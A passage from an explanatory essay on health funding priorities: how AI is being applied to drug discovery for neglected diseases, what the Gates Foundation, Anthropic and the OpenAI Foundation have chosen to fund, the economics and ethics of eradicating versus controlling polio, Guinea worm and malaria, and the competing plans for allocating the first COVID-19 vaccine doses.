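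The fund's flat rate follows the total-benefit view. It would correct the market's bias towards people with money, since averting a DALY would earn as much for a villager as for a banker, but it wouldn't give the villager extra weight. Rare diseases would stay unattractive. A prioritarian could support the fund if it paid more per DALY for worse-off patients, though settling the weights would take a long argument.

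### What AI has produced so far

By late 2026 AI had sped up early laboratory work, but most of the resulting drug candidates were years from reaching patients. In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported that Claude could design protein binders, molecules that attach to a chosen target in the body, at least as well as leading human experts. It succeeded against 14 of 15 targets in tests run by two outside laboratories, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

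Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes work with six partners, including Bristol Myers Squibb. The results so far mostly concern diseases that already attract companies. Qazinform's *Anthropic reports early progress in using Claude to accelerate drug development* says that researchers at Generate Biomedicines used Claude to redesign genetic instructions for a cancer therapy that modifies a patient's own immune cells. One design was about 70% shorter than the standard version and led cells to make roughly ten times as many of the receptors that recognise a tumour. The article also reports that Claude generated about 35,000 antibody designs for food allergies in a month, and three appeared to beat a standard medicine in one laboratory test.

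Anthropic's own work on rare diseases is most advanced for two forms of muscular dystrophy. It bought Mithril Medicine, whose founder had used Claude to coordinate experiments at 11 outside laboratories and got promising results in mice in under 18 months. The first human trial could begin in late 2028 at the earliest. Work on the diseases of poor countries is less advanced. Under Anthropic's partnership with the Gates Foundation, research centres will use Claude to predict drug candidates for HPV and pre-eclampsia, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Gates Foundation launch $200 million partnership for AI in health, education*. Acoziborole, the year's clearest success against a neglected disease, was in development long before current AI models existed.

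Commercial AI drug projects started earlier, but their results were also inconclusive. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, told Tech Brew (2025) that the first wave of AI-designed drugs was entering early trials and that it was too soon to judge them. Narasimhan expects AI to cut development from twelve years to seven or eight and perhaps to double the success rate from 8% to 16%. He attributes about 40% of current development time, or a little under five years, to gathering information and running operations, so AI would have to eliminate nearly all of that time to meet his estimate. AI would hardly shorten the time that animals and patients take to respond to a drug.

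AI will probably help some projects more than others, which could change the ranking of the three diseases in a way that doubling every project's chance of success would not. Models learn from data, and researchers have collected far more on cancer than on most parasites, so the commercially attractive diseases could gain the most. A funder that relies on last year's success rates might then miss a change in where its money does the most good. But a funder that follows AI's strengths without checking whether the research would happen anyway would end up paying for work that companies are already rushing to do.

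### What the funders have chosen

In 2026 the Gates Foundation announced at least $1 billion over two years for AI. Of this, 40% will go to health, 40% to education, 10% to agriculture and 10% to shared resources such as datasets in neglected languages (Hindustan Times, *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to help build and deliver equitable AI*). The health share, about $400 million, includes diagnosis and tools for clinics as well as new drugs and vaccines. Bill Gates said in January that delivery matters even more than drug discovery (Observer, *Bill Gates and OpenAI Join Forces to Launch A.I. Health Program*, 2026).

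The Gates Foundation describes its aim in two ways. *AI for Equity* refers to "people most often left out", which is close to the priority view. *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026) says the benefits should reach "those who stand to benefit the most", which taken literally is the total-benefit view. In global health the two views often lead to the same choice, because a cheap vaccine can add sixty years to a poor child's life. They lead to different choices when someone is very badly off and hard to help, such as a patient with an untreatable disease in a war zone. The foundation's portfolio as a whole fits the priority view best, though part of the education money is for American classrooms.

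Anthropic and the foundation chose to start with polio, HPV and pre-eclampsia, which all cause serious harm in poor countries. CNA reports that companies have found HPV and pre-eclampsia less attractive to research. Choosing those two therefore fits both the total-benefit view, once additionality counts, and the priority view. Polio is a different case because the aim is to eradicate it. Effective HPV vaccines already exist, so when the partners estimate the benefit of a new drug, they should count only the illness that vaccination and screening would not have prevented. The partnership also covers better forecasting of where to send malaria and tuberculosis treatments, as Journal de l'Économie's *Santé, éducation... Anthropic et la fondation Gates s'allient* notes. Forecasting could help patients years sooner than a new drug could.

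Anthropic's own drug programmes are harder to classify. In WTOP's *AI giant Anthropic creates drug research tool, plans its own studies*, Kauderer-Abrams said the company can pursue diseases that "otherwise wouldn't be addressed". This argument from additionality supports any neglected project, however few people it helps. By "neglected" he meant diseases that offer companies less profit. Some rare diseases of rich countries don't fit that description well, because insurers there sometimes pay more than a million dollars per patient. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026) reports a commercial motive too. Focusing on neglected diseases keeps Anthropic from competing with the drug companies that buy its tools, and teaches it what those customers need.

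The muscular dystrophy work could still be a good choice on the priority view if the children have very few healthy years and the research is cheap. Anthropic also offers $50,000 in credits to individual rare-disease projects, which might be worth spending for even a small chance of helping a few hundred children. Outsiders can't check either judgement without published estimates of the cost, the chance of success and the health gained.

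The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has far more money to give. In 2025 it pledged $25 billion to health and to protection against AI's risks, and it planned to spend at least $1 billion across all its programmes in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Its first science programme is on Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) explain in *Public Data for Health* that the disease affects many families and that they believe AI can help scientists find better treatments. Both reasons fit the total-benefit view, but they don't account for what other funders would do anyway. American public funding alone is already about $3.7 billion a year in this area, so the foundation's case depends on funding approaches that existing funders have overlooked.

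There is a stronger case that its second programme will fund work that would not happen otherwise. It will spend more than $125 million on open scientific data that no single institution has enough reason to pay for. One project will measure how the body absorbs and distributes drugs, so that AI models can learn to predict it. Another will try to buy and publish the records of failed drug programmes. If such data raised the chance of success by one percentage point for each of the three invented projects, it would avert 41,000 DALYs in expectation, a tenth of what the malaria vaccine adds. But the same data could serve hundreds of projects.

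Even when data is free, companies will use it mainly for diseases that are profitable to treat. ABC7 Los Angeles' *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant* (2026) reports that about a third of the money, $40 million, goes to the University of North Carolina for data on personalised cancer vaccines. These vaccines require sequencing each patient's tumour, so they will probably reach rich hospitals first. The foundation has also named diseases with high mortality and high burden as a health priority, according to Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm, pledges $1 billion*. If it funds research on malaria or tuberculosis, which is short of money, both the total-benefit and priority views would support that spending.

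Alphabet, Google's parent company, is pursuing drug discovery commercially through Isomorphic Labs, which Demis Hassabis co-founded. Isomorphic's investors can expect it to favour drugs that sell, which adds to the crowding in cancer research and other profitable fields.

If AI produces many promising molecules for neglected diseases, someone will have to test them on patients. Product development partnerships have done this work, but their budgets are shrinking. The Global Fund's *Progress Against the World's Deadliest Infectious Diseases Is on a Knife-Edge* (2026) describes the 2025 cuts to international health funding as unprecedented in scale and speed. An AI company that wants its malaria or HPV candidates to reach patients may therefore do more good by paying for a trial than by designing more molecules.

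## Choosing between eradicating a disease and controlling it

Anthropic and the Gates Foundation chose polio as one of the first three diseases in their partnership, though the wild virus paralysed only 52 people in 2025, according to *Polio Global update* (2026). If funders ranked diseases by burden alone, polio would come near the bottom. The argument for working on it is that a few more years of effort might eradicate it. A funder has to value that chance differently from the benefit of a new drug.

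### What eradication requires

Controlling a disease means reducing the number of cases with measures that have to continue. Eliminating it means bringing new infections to zero in one region. Eradicating it means bringing them to zero worldwide, permanently and by deliberate effort, so that the measures can stop. The Carter Center's *Program definition* adds a stage called extinction, when the germ no longer exists even in laboratories. Smallpox is eradicated but not extinct, because one American and one Russian laboratory still keep the virus.

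Officials also talk about eliminating a disease "as a public health problem", which only means reducing it below a chosen level, such as one case of leprosy per 10,000 people. CIDRAP's *WHO highlights major progress as 63 nations report eliminating at least 1* includes this weaker kind of success in its count of countries that have eliminated a neglected tropical disease.

An infection dies out when each case causes fewer than one new case on average. If one case would infect R people in a population without immunity, at least 1 − 1/R of the population must be immune. Smallpox, with an R of about 5, required about 80%. Measles, with an R of about 15, requires about 93%. Africanews' *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (2026) reports that 84% of the world's children got a first dose of measles vaccine in 2025 and 77% got a second. In low-income countries, only 57% got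 the second. Large or disruptive outbreaks hit 59 countries that year, 11 of which had been declared free of measles.

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to use elimination and eradication correctly in infectious disease reporting* (2025) lists three biological and technical conditions for eradication on which most sources agree: an effective way to interrupt transmission, a test accurate enough to track the disease, and no place for the germ to survive outside humans. Influenza fails the last condition because it also infects animals, and tetanus fails it because its bacterium lives in the environment. Meeting all three conditions isn't enough to justify a campaign. Dowdle notes in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* that health resources are limited, so planners also have to consider what else the money could do.

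Smallpox met the conditions for eradication unusually well. Almost everybody who caught it developed a visible rash, and no animal carried it. Polio is harder to track because only about one infected person in 200 is paralysed, so the virus can spread through a district for months before anyone notices.

### Why eradication can be such a bargain

The economist Scott Barrett has done the best-known work on the economics of eradication. His *Eradication versus control* treats eradication as an investment. A country that controls a disease must pay for vaccines every year forever, while a successful eradication campaign costs more for a limited time but then saves all later vaccination costs, a saving Barrett calls the "dividend".

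In the mathematical model in *Optimal disease eradication* (Barrett and Hoel, 2007), the dividend means that if eradication is feasible, the best policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication, and never a high rate maintained indefinitely. Suppose a disease would die out if 90% of children were immune, and every country already pays to protect 85%. Protecting another 5% for a few years would let every country stop paying. But this holds only if somebody can reach that additional 5% everywhere. Rich countries keep measles vaccination very high year after year because measles persists elsewhere.

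Smallpox shows how large the dividend from eradication can be. The disease still killed 1.5 to 2 million people in 1967, and eradicating it was worth about $1.35 billion a year to the world. Barrett compares this with about $100 million in international funding and, at a discount rate of 3%, finds a benefit-cost ratio of about 450 to 1. That ratio is too high because, as he also writes, rich countries paid only about a third of the cost of eliminating smallpox from developing countries. The full cost was probably nearer $300 million, and the ratio nearer 150 to 1.

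Rich and poor countries both gained, for different reasons. The United States saved about $150 million a year, mostly because it could stop vaccinating its own people against a disease it no longer had. India gained about as much, mainly because fewer of its people fell ill. On these figures, the United States would have gained far more than it spent even if it had paid the campaign's whole international cost. Yet the campaign was always short of money, and Sweden and others had to fill the gap. Barrett suggests that each government hoped the others would pay, and that the gains were spread too thinly within each country for anyone to lobby hard for them.

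Ordinary disease control doesn't give rich countries the same incentive. Once a country has eliminated measles at home, paying for measles control abroad is essentially aid. Control in one country also weakens its neighbours' reasons to act, since they import fewer cases.

### How one country can undo the work

Whether eradication succeeds depends on the place where it is hardest. Barrett analyses this as a game between countries. If each country gains enough from eliminating the disease alone, eradication follows without any agreement. If each would eliminate it only if all the others did, they need assurance that the others will. The most difficult case is when the last infected country would lose by eliminating the disease, though the world as a whole would gain. Somebody must then pay that country or compel it, and WHO has no power to compel. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* concludes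 that eradication will generally require strong international institutions.

Ethiopia came close to this position in the smallpox campaign. The form of smallpox there was mild, and *Towards the endgame and beyond* describes famine as a much bigger problem for the country. Parents can face a similar conflict. When a disease has almost disappeared, a side effect may seem a bigger risk than infection, so some parents refuse the vaccine at the stage when each refusal matters most.

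The last people to be reached are the most expensive to protect. *From cervical cancer elimination to eradication of vaccine-type human papillomavirus* cites estimates that vaccinating hard-to-reach children against measles costs about $38 per child in Bangladesh and $27 in Ethiopia, compared with about $1 before vaccination was extended to them. The extra money pays for travelling to remote areas, persuading parents and registering children whom earlier rounds missed. Eradicating the strains of HPV that vaccines cover would raise the same problem, and programmes would have to vaccinate boys as well as girls.

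The end of an eradication campaign can look absurdly expensive if its cost is divided only by the cases that remain. A programme that spends $20 million in a year with ten cases left is spending $2 million per remaining case, but the money also prevents the thousands of cases that would return if the programme stopped.

### A worked campaign

Suppose control of an invented disease costs $100 million a year. A discount rate of 3% means that $103 million next year counts the same as $100 million today, so paying for control for ever costs $100 million ÷ 0.03, or $3.33 billion in today's money. An eradication campaign would replace control and cost $500 million a year for eight years. Its cost today is

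$500 million × (1 − 1.03⁻⁸) ÷ 0.03 = $3.51 billion.

The campaign has a 70% chance of success. If it fails, control resumes in the ninth year, at a present value cost of $2.63 billion. The 30% chance of failure therefore adds $0.79 billion to the campaign's expected cost, bringing it to $4.30 billion, which is $0.97 billion more than the cost of control.

The choice of discount rate can reverse this result:

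| Discount rate | Control for ever | Campaign with a 70% chance of success | Campaign compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10.00 billion | $6.60 billion | saves $3.40 billion |
| 2% | $5.00 billion | $4.94 billion | saves $0.06 billion |
| 3% | $3.33 billion | $4.30 billion | costs $0.97 billion more |
| 5% | $2.00 billion | $3.64 billion | costs $1.64 billion more |

At a 3% discount rate, the campaign needs health gains to justify it. If control still leaves 2,000 cases a year, and each case causes a loss of 10 DALYs, the campaign would avert about 370,000 DALYs in expectation, at about $2,600 per DALY. This estimate also discounts health at 3% and ignores any cases that the campaign prevents in its first eight years. For the same $0.97 billion, bed nets would avert about 3.2 million DALYs at $300 per DALY, the invented price from the comparison with a malaria vaccine.

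Antillon, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Economic evaluation of disease elimination*, developed a similar comparison for sleeping sickness that shows funders what they would be paying for elimination itself. It starts with the strategy that averts the most illness for the money, then estimates how much efficiency a funder gives up by switching to one more likely to reach elimination.

The calculation changes once the campaign is under way, because money already spent can't be recovered. Suppose the eight years have passed, a few cases remain, and the managers ask for one more year at $500 million. If they succeed, nobody will have to pay for control again. At a 3% discount rate, the extra year is worth funding on cost alone if its chance of success is above about 12%. A campaign that was a poor investment at the start can therefore be worth finishing. But the managers can make the same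 argument every year, so a funder should check whether their earlier estimates of success were realistic.

### Four diseases

| Disease | Earlier burden | Latest count | Money spent on eradication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 1.5 to 2 million deaths in 1967 | None since 1978 | About $300 million |
| Polio (wild virus) | About 350,000 cases in 1988 | 52 cases in 2025, at least 54 so far in 2026 | Roughly $20 billion |
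| Guinea worm | About 3.5 million cases in the mid-1980s | 10 human cases in 2025 | $500 million from the Carter Center alone |
| Malaria | Present across much of the world in 1950 | Over 26 million infections in the Democratic Republic of the Congo alone in 2025 | No global eradication campaign since 1969 |

In 2004 Barrett wrote that the polio campaign expected to reach zero cases by about 2005. Instead, annual cases of wild polio have fluctuated near zero, with 33 in 2018, 176 in 2019, 6 in 2021 and 99 in 2024. Afghanistan had 42 cases by 23 October 2026, twice its total for 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Afghan officials blamed the return of refugees from Pakistan. Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026) reports 12 cases in Pakistan by 4 December, compared with 31 in 2025 and about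 20,000 a year in the early 1990s. The two countries' combined total for 2026 is already higher than for 2025.

Africa has had no indigenous wild polio since it was certified free of it in 2020, but it still has outbreaks from the oral vaccine. The vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which can spread among unvaccinated children and regain the ability to paralyse. *World Polio Day* (Ake, 2026) reports that African campaigns reached 168 million children in the first nine months of 2026. But countries were short of money and had to concentrate on the areas at highest risk, and extra vaccination rounds in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had no funding.

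The vaccine's risks also reduce the savings from eradication. Barrett cites an expected saving of $1.5 billion a year, worth $50 billion today at a 3% discount rate, but countries would save this only if they could stop vaccinating. Health agencies now plan to keep using an injected vaccine, which contains no live virus, for years after the last case. Finishing the campaign could still be worth far more than the remaining cost, and the money governments have already spent is no reason to stop or continue.

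Guinea worm causes extreme pain but seldom kills. People swallow its larvae in dirty water, and about a year later a worm up to a metre long emerges through the skin. There is no vaccine or drug for it. CBS News' *A year after Jimmy Carter's death, the disease he swore to eradicate* describes how volunteers taught villagers to filter water through cloth and keep infected people out of ponds, often with rewards of $100 or more for reporting a case. The ten human cases in 2025 were in Chad, Ethiopia and South Sudan. But El Nuevo Día's *El mundo se acerca a la erradicación del gusano de Guinea humano* (2026) lists six countries that together reported 683 infected animals, 445 of them in Cameroon. One condition for eradication is that the disease depends on human beings. The worm no longer clearly meets it, so getting from ten human cases to zero may be much harder than it appears.

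Rich countries never had to protect their people against Guinea worm, so eradicating it would not save them that expense. Barrett's argument that they would pay out of self-interest therefore doesn't apply, which may be why a charity has led the work. Fitzpatrick, Sankara and colleagues (2017) point out in *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* that WHO must certify every country as free of transmission before anyone can declare the disease eradicated, so costs continue after the last case.

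Malaria can return when a campaign stops before eradicating it. WHO launched a worldwide eradication programme in 1955, relying heavily on the insecticide DDT, and abandoned the goal in 1969. Sri Lanka had fewer than twenty recorded cases in 1963 but hundreds of thousands a year by the end of the decade. The parasite can live in people without symptoms, one common species lies dormant in the liver for months, and past infection doesn't give lasting protection.

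Control can still prevent many malaria deaths. In Burkina Faso, recorded malaria deaths fell by 44% in one year, from around 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025 (allAfrica, *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden*, 2026). The Democratic Republic of the Congo recorded 29,938 in 2025 (Boechat, *DRC records nearly 30,000 malaria deaths in 2025*, 2026). Reducing deaths there by a tenth would save about 3,000 lives a year, probably more than ending polio would save each year for the next few years.

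### What each rule recommends

On the total-benefit view, the choice depends on how far ahead the funder looks. Many philosophers think that a year of health matters equally whenever somebody lives it. If the funder in the worked example discounts money but not health, the campaign averts 14,000 DALYs in expectation for every year that the disease would otherwise have continued. It would overtake the bed nets after about 230 years, but few diseases can be predicted that far ahead. If a cheap cure would have arrived within 30 years anyway, the campaign would avert only about 300,000 DALYs. So a utilitarian who expects rapid medical progress from AI has less reason to pay for eradication now, unless the campaign is already close to success.

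The priority view gives extra weight to helping the remote and very poor people among whom the last polio cases occur, but it doesn't necessarily favour eradicating polio over treating their other illnesses. The virus persists in southern Afghanistan and in the Bannu area of north-western Pakistan, where families often lack other basic services and children also die of pneumonia, diarrhoea and complications of birth. If treating those illnesses averts more DALYs for the same money among the same children, no degree of priority for the worse-off can favour eradicating polio, since every child gets the same weight. Memish and Ahmed (2026), in *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed*, acknowledge that repeated polio campaigns frustrate families who have little other health care. Combining the vaccine with other services would help the children more and might also make parents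 more willing to accept the vaccine.

Most of the people eradication protects haven't been born yet, and they may be better off than today's poor. If so, a prioritarian would give their gains less weight, even without discounting the future. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* (2015) warns that the most efficient eradication strategy may not put the poorest first, though ending a disease should eventually make health more equal. For example, a campaign might clear the cities quickly and leave the villages until last. A prioritarian might accept a slower or more expensive campaign that started in the villages.

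Widest distribution is the rule that most strongly supports eradication, because everyone who would have faced the disease or needed the vaccine gains something, including the roughly 130 million children born each year. Under this rule, a Swiss child who avoids one injection counts as much as an Afghan child who avoids paralysis. The rule also gives an odd result near the end of a campaign if rich countries will keep vaccinating as a precaution, because the number of beneficiaries then falls sharply even though the children at real risk gain just as much.

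### Whether eradication has a value of its own

The bioethicist Arthur Caplan questioned the pursuit of the last polio cases in *Is Disease Eradication Ethical?* (2009). He worried that the campaign used money and health workers that could meet other needs, and thought that control might be a better aim. In *The Ethics of Disease Eradication* (2014), the philosopher James Wilson argued more broadly that eradication is not an exceptional moral goal and needs the same kinds of justification as any other health policy.

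Supporters often reply that eradication permanently benefits future generations. That is a strong reason for it, but an analyst who counts future cases has already included this benefit and shouldn't count it again. We can test whether eradication has any further value by comparing two worlds in which nobody ever catches the disease again, one because the germ is gone and the other because a perfectly reliable control programme stops every infection at no cost. If the worlds are equally good, eradication matters because it protects people and saves money. Somebody who prefers the first world must value the achievement itself, and it is hard to see why a sick child elsewhere should wait for treatment for the sake of that achievement.

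Fairness is a more convincing reason to finish eradicating polio. Rich countries eliminated the disease decades ago, and stopping now would leave it mainly to children in poor and violent places. Those children could complain that the world gave up when their turn came. But their complaint would be about both their poor health and how others have treated them, and better health care of other kinds could address part of it.

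Fairness can also be a reason not to pursue eradication. Barrett reports that even the poorest countries paid between a quarter and a half of the local costs of polio eradication, while the United States expected to save about $230 million a year once vaccination stopped. A poor country might reasonably have preferred to spend its share on fighting something deadlier. Rich governments that want these savings should pay the extra cost of eradicating a disease rather than controlling it, and should fund some of the other services that the same families need. That would answer much of Caplan's objection, though the campaign's nurses would still be unavailable for other work.

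### Where AI could change the calculation

AI could make an eradication campaign shorter, cheaper or more likely to succeed. In the worked example, cutting the campaign from eight years to six would still leave it about $0.21 billion more expensive than control. Raising its chance of success from 70% to 90% without shortening it would leave it $0.44 billion more expensive. With both improvements, it would cost about $0.35 billion less than control. But AI could also improve control, which could weaken the case for eradication. If AI halved the cost of control to $50 million a year without improving the original campaign, the campaign would cost $2.24 billion more than control.

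Surveillance is a good use for AI because a campaign must find infections before they spread. African laboratories tested more than 100,000 polio samples in 2025, according to Ake, and in March 2026 genetic links between viruses helped guide a joint campaign in Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Namibia. AI could help predict where a virus will spread next, or use satellite images to find settlements missing from official maps. It could also help sort reports of Guinea worm. Health workers investigated more than a million of these in 2025. However, an earlier warning does little good if nobody has paid for the vaccination round that should follow.

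Better tests may be even more valuable. Adam Weiss, who directs the Carter Center's Guinea worm programme, told El Nuevo Día that the programme's next step is to develop tests, especially for animals, that detect the worm well before symptoms appear. Villagers could then keep an infected dog away from water before it can spread the worm. Such tests often use protein binders, which AI models can already design.

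For polio, AI could help design a vaccine that is easier to store and cannot regain the ability to cause paralysis. This could prevent many of Africa's outbreaks and make it safer to stop vaccinating, so it is the most promising target for Anthropic and the Gates Foundation. For malaria, a vaccine that gives long protection after a single dose would help. So could a gene drive, a genetic change that mosquitoes pass to nearly all their offspring instead of the usual half. It could spread through a wild population and make the mosquitoes infertile or unable to carry malaria, without visits to each household.

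None of this would have helped the five-year-old boy in Bannu whose paralysis Pakistan confirmed on 4 December. Arab News reports that security restrictions have kept vaccinators from some children in his district. Militants and some clerics have falsely claimed that the vaccine causes infertility, and in November suspected militants killed two police officers guarding a vaccination team. In Afghanistan, some families must travel to a vaccination site because vaccinators don't visit their homes. Memish and Ahmed call visiting every home the quickest and most effective method, and think female health workers whom local families already trust are best placed to do it. A better vaccine might need fewer visits, but health workers would still have to make them.

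### Forecasts of ending disease

Several leaders of AI companies expect AI to end most disease. Hassabis said in a 2025 television interview that ending all disease might be within reach in about a decade. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He expected this to bring reliable prevention and treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases. He wrote that whether those diseases disappear everywhere depends on poverty and inequality, and he thought perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

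Effective vaccines have existed for polio since the 1950s and for measles since the 1960s. Yet measles killed an estimated 72,000 people in 2025, and the campaign to eradicate polio is more than twenty years past its target date. Smallpox is a more encouraging precedent. An intensified campaign ended it in about ten years, although the vaccine was already over 150 years old when that campaign began. This history is strong evidence against Hassabis's timetable if ending disease means that nobody suffers from it any longer, but it doesn't refute Amodei's prediction about what science will produce.

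Amodei's figure of one half is more plausible, because control measures can spread quickly and succeed without reaching everyone. Measles deaths fell by 91% between 2000 and 2025, and Burkina Faso's malaria deaths fell by nearly half in a single year. Eradication allows far fewer gaps in coverage. A programme that protected 95% of children would control a disease very well, but it could still fail to eradicate it if the other 5% lived close together.

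Amodei anticipated part of this problem, noting that a single-dose malaria vaccine would be easier to deliver and that changing mosquitoes could replace millions of individual treatments with a few central actions. Such tools could make malaria eradication go very differently from polio eradication, but they also need public consent. In August 2025, Burkina Faso's government halted the work of Target Malaria, a research project that had just released genetically modified mosquitoes there, even though those mosquitoes did not carry a gene drive.

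## Deciding who goes first while supply is short

Factories can seldom make enough of an effective new vaccine or drug for everyone in the first year, so some people have to get it before others. COVID-19 was the fullest test of how to choose that order. By September 2020, three months before the first vaccinations outside trials, there were two detailed plans for sharing doses among countries. Both were meant to guide COVAX, a joint purchasing scheme that WHO set up with Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, and CEPI, which funds vaccine research.

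### Two plans for the first doses

The first plan came from WHO (2020). *An ethical framework for global vaccine allocation* (Emanuel, Persad and colleagues, 2020) set out the second, the Fair Priority Model. The 19 scholars who wrote it included Norheim, who had led Norway's committee on priorities, and Buchanan.

| | WHO plan | Fair Priority Model |
|---|---|---|
| First | Doses for 3% of every country's population | Countries where a dose prevents the most premature death |
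| Next | Equal percentages until every country has doses for 20% | Countries where a dose also prevents the most poverty and lost income |
| Last | Faster deliveries to countries at higher risk, if supply is still very short | Countries with the most transmission, until all can stop the virus spreading |

WHO chose 3% because health workers make up at most about that share of any population, and 20% because it would cover most old people and people with dangerous medical conditions. Its main reasons for giving every country the same percentage were practical. Nobody knew where the epidemic would be worst when vaccines arrived, and with a fixed share, governments and manufacturers knew what to expect. Equal percentages might also persuade more governments to join, since a rich country that expected no vaccine from the pool for a year would have had little reason to pay into it.

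Emanuel and colleagues object that equal percentages treat countries in different situations alike. Nobody would share out HIV drugs by population instead of by the number of people with HIV. Emanuel said in Scientific American's *How to Decide Who Should Get a COVID-19 Vaccine First* that international aid normally goes to the people who are suffering most. WHO's own ethics advisers had listed population shares as only one option. They gave first place to the best overall outcome in ending the pandemic and second place to the greatest need.

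The Fair Priority Model measures premature death in standard expected years of life lost. Each death counts as the number of further years a person of that age could expect to live in a population with the lowest death rates found anywhere. A death at 50 counts three or four times as much as a death at 80, and it counts the same in Chad as in Switzerland, although the Swiss patient would probably have lived longer. Emanuel and colleagues say this combines limiting harm with priority for the disadvantaged, because early deaths are more common in poor countries. But a banker and a farmer who both die at 50 count the same. The first phase applies the total-benefit view with a well-chosen unit, and it helps the worst-off only to the extent that they die younger.

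The second phase is harder to defend as a whole. It adds two economic measures, the reduction in the poverty gap (how far poor people's incomes fall below a poverty line) and the national income that each dose would save. The second measure can favour rich countries, because it ranks a dose that saves $100 of income in Switzerland above one that saves $10 in Chad, even though the $10 probably matters more. Emanuel and colleagues leave open how much weight each measure should have, and the choice could change the order of countries.

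WHO's strongest reply is that countries report deaths too inconsistently, which is why it left death rates out of its own risk measures. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) later showed that official reports implied about 37,000 COVID-19 deaths in low-income countries by December 2021, while estimates based on excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) implied about 1.1 million. A plan that relied on reported deaths would have sent the poorest countries far too few doses. Emanuel and colleagues answer that every serious measure needs approximations, and that population size is easy to count but misses what matters. That is true, but a thirtyfold error could easily do more harm than equal shares would.

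Other critics thought the model would reward governments that had handled the pandemic badly. Emanuel and colleagues reply that doctors treat smokers for lung cancer, and that most residents had little say in their government's response. They would also send doses to authoritarian countries, attaching conditions only in extreme cases, such as a ruling elite hoarding the vaccine. *Combatting Covid-19* calls the model "unethically selective" for ranking some deaths above others, a criticism that resembles Harris's objection to fair innings.

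Neither plan could work if rich countries kept every dose they bought. Emanuel and colleagues accept that a government may favour its own citizens until it has enough doses to keep each infection from causing more than one new infection on average. After that, they think it should release doses to countries that have failed to do this by other means, if the doses would prevent substantial harm there. Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Global Vaccine Distribution, Part Two, with Ezekiel J. Emanuel* (2021) introduces their later version, called Fair Priority for Residents.

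### Two countries and 100 million doses

Suppose there are 100 million doses of a single-dose vaccine that always prevents death. Without it, the disease would kill 1 in 1,000 of the 100 million people in Country A and 3 in 1,000 of the 300 million people in Country B.

| Allocation | Lives saved in A | Lives saved in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares by population (25 million to A, 75 million to B) | 25,000 | 225,000 | 250,000 |
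| All to B | 0 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| All to A | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

Splitting the supply equally saves 50,000 fewer lives than sending it all to B. If B is also poorer, the total-benefit view and the priority view both favour B, and the only reason left for equal shares is to give every country something.

The answer changes if some people in each country are at much higher risk than others, as old people were with COVID-19. Suppose 10 million people in A have a risk of 8 in 1,000 and 60 million in B have a risk of 10 in 1,000, while each country's total deaths stay the same. If both countries vaccinate these high-risk groups first, sharing doses by population saves about 702,000 lives, and sending them all to B saves only 650,000. The best plan covers the high-risk groups in both countries, gives the remaining doses to B and saves 717,500. Sharing by population comes within about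 2% of that without requiring anyone to measure the risks in each country.

Hogan, Winskill and colleagues (2021), in *Within-country age-based prioritisation, global allocation, and public health impact of a vaccine*, found much the same in a model with 2 billion doses for the world. When doses were shared among countries in proportion to population, vaccinating all ages together averted 650 deaths per million people, and starting with the over-65s averted 1,324. When countries vaccinated all ages together, supplying rich countries first averted 513 deaths per million, and supplying low- and lower-middle-income countries first averted 597. Prioritising by age therefore made a larger difference than changing which countries went first.

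When Hogan and colleagues allocated doses to avert the most deaths, 1,672 per million, high-income countries got a third of the doses with only 16% of the world's people, because so many of their residents are old. Low-income countries got 6%. When they maximised years of life instead, the low-income share rose to 26%. Almost all of the increase came out of upper-middle-income countries' share, and high-income countries' share didn't change. A planner who treats the choice between deaths and years of life as a technical detail could therefore change the poorest countries' share fourfold without realising it.

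### What happened to the doses

Rich governments mostly made their own deals with manufacturers. By December 2021 COVAX had allocated 730 million doses, while the world had used about 8 billion, according to WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022*. Donors had also earmarked many of the doses they gave through COVAX for particular countries, so COVAX could not allocate those doses by its own rules.

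*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023) reports that by October 2021, high- and upper-middle-income countries had given more than 100 vaccine doses per 100 people, lower-middle-income countries just over 40, and low-income countries 3.6. *Voluntariness or legal obligation?* notes that the least developed countries could not guarantee vaccines even for health professionals. The next table uses estimates from Watson and colleagues, which exclude China.

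| Income group | Fully vaccinated by 8 December 2021 | Excess deaths in the pandemic to that date | Deaths averted by vaccines | Deaths averted per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 68.8% | 2.5 million | 8.0 million | 66 |
| Upper-middle | 50.1% | 4.7 million | 4.2 million | 37 |
| Lower-middle | 29.8% | 9.7 million | 7.4 million | 22 |
| Low | 3.6% | 1.1 million | 0.2 million | 3 |

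Vaccines averted more deaths per dose in high-income countries than in low-income ones, 46 per 10,000 doses compared with 26. This gap reflects more than need, so it doesn't by itself justify the order in which countries got vaccines. Rich countries had more effective vaccines, and many lifted their restrictions as they vaccinated. The model assumes they would have lifted restrictions even without vaccines, which raises its estimate of deaths averted.

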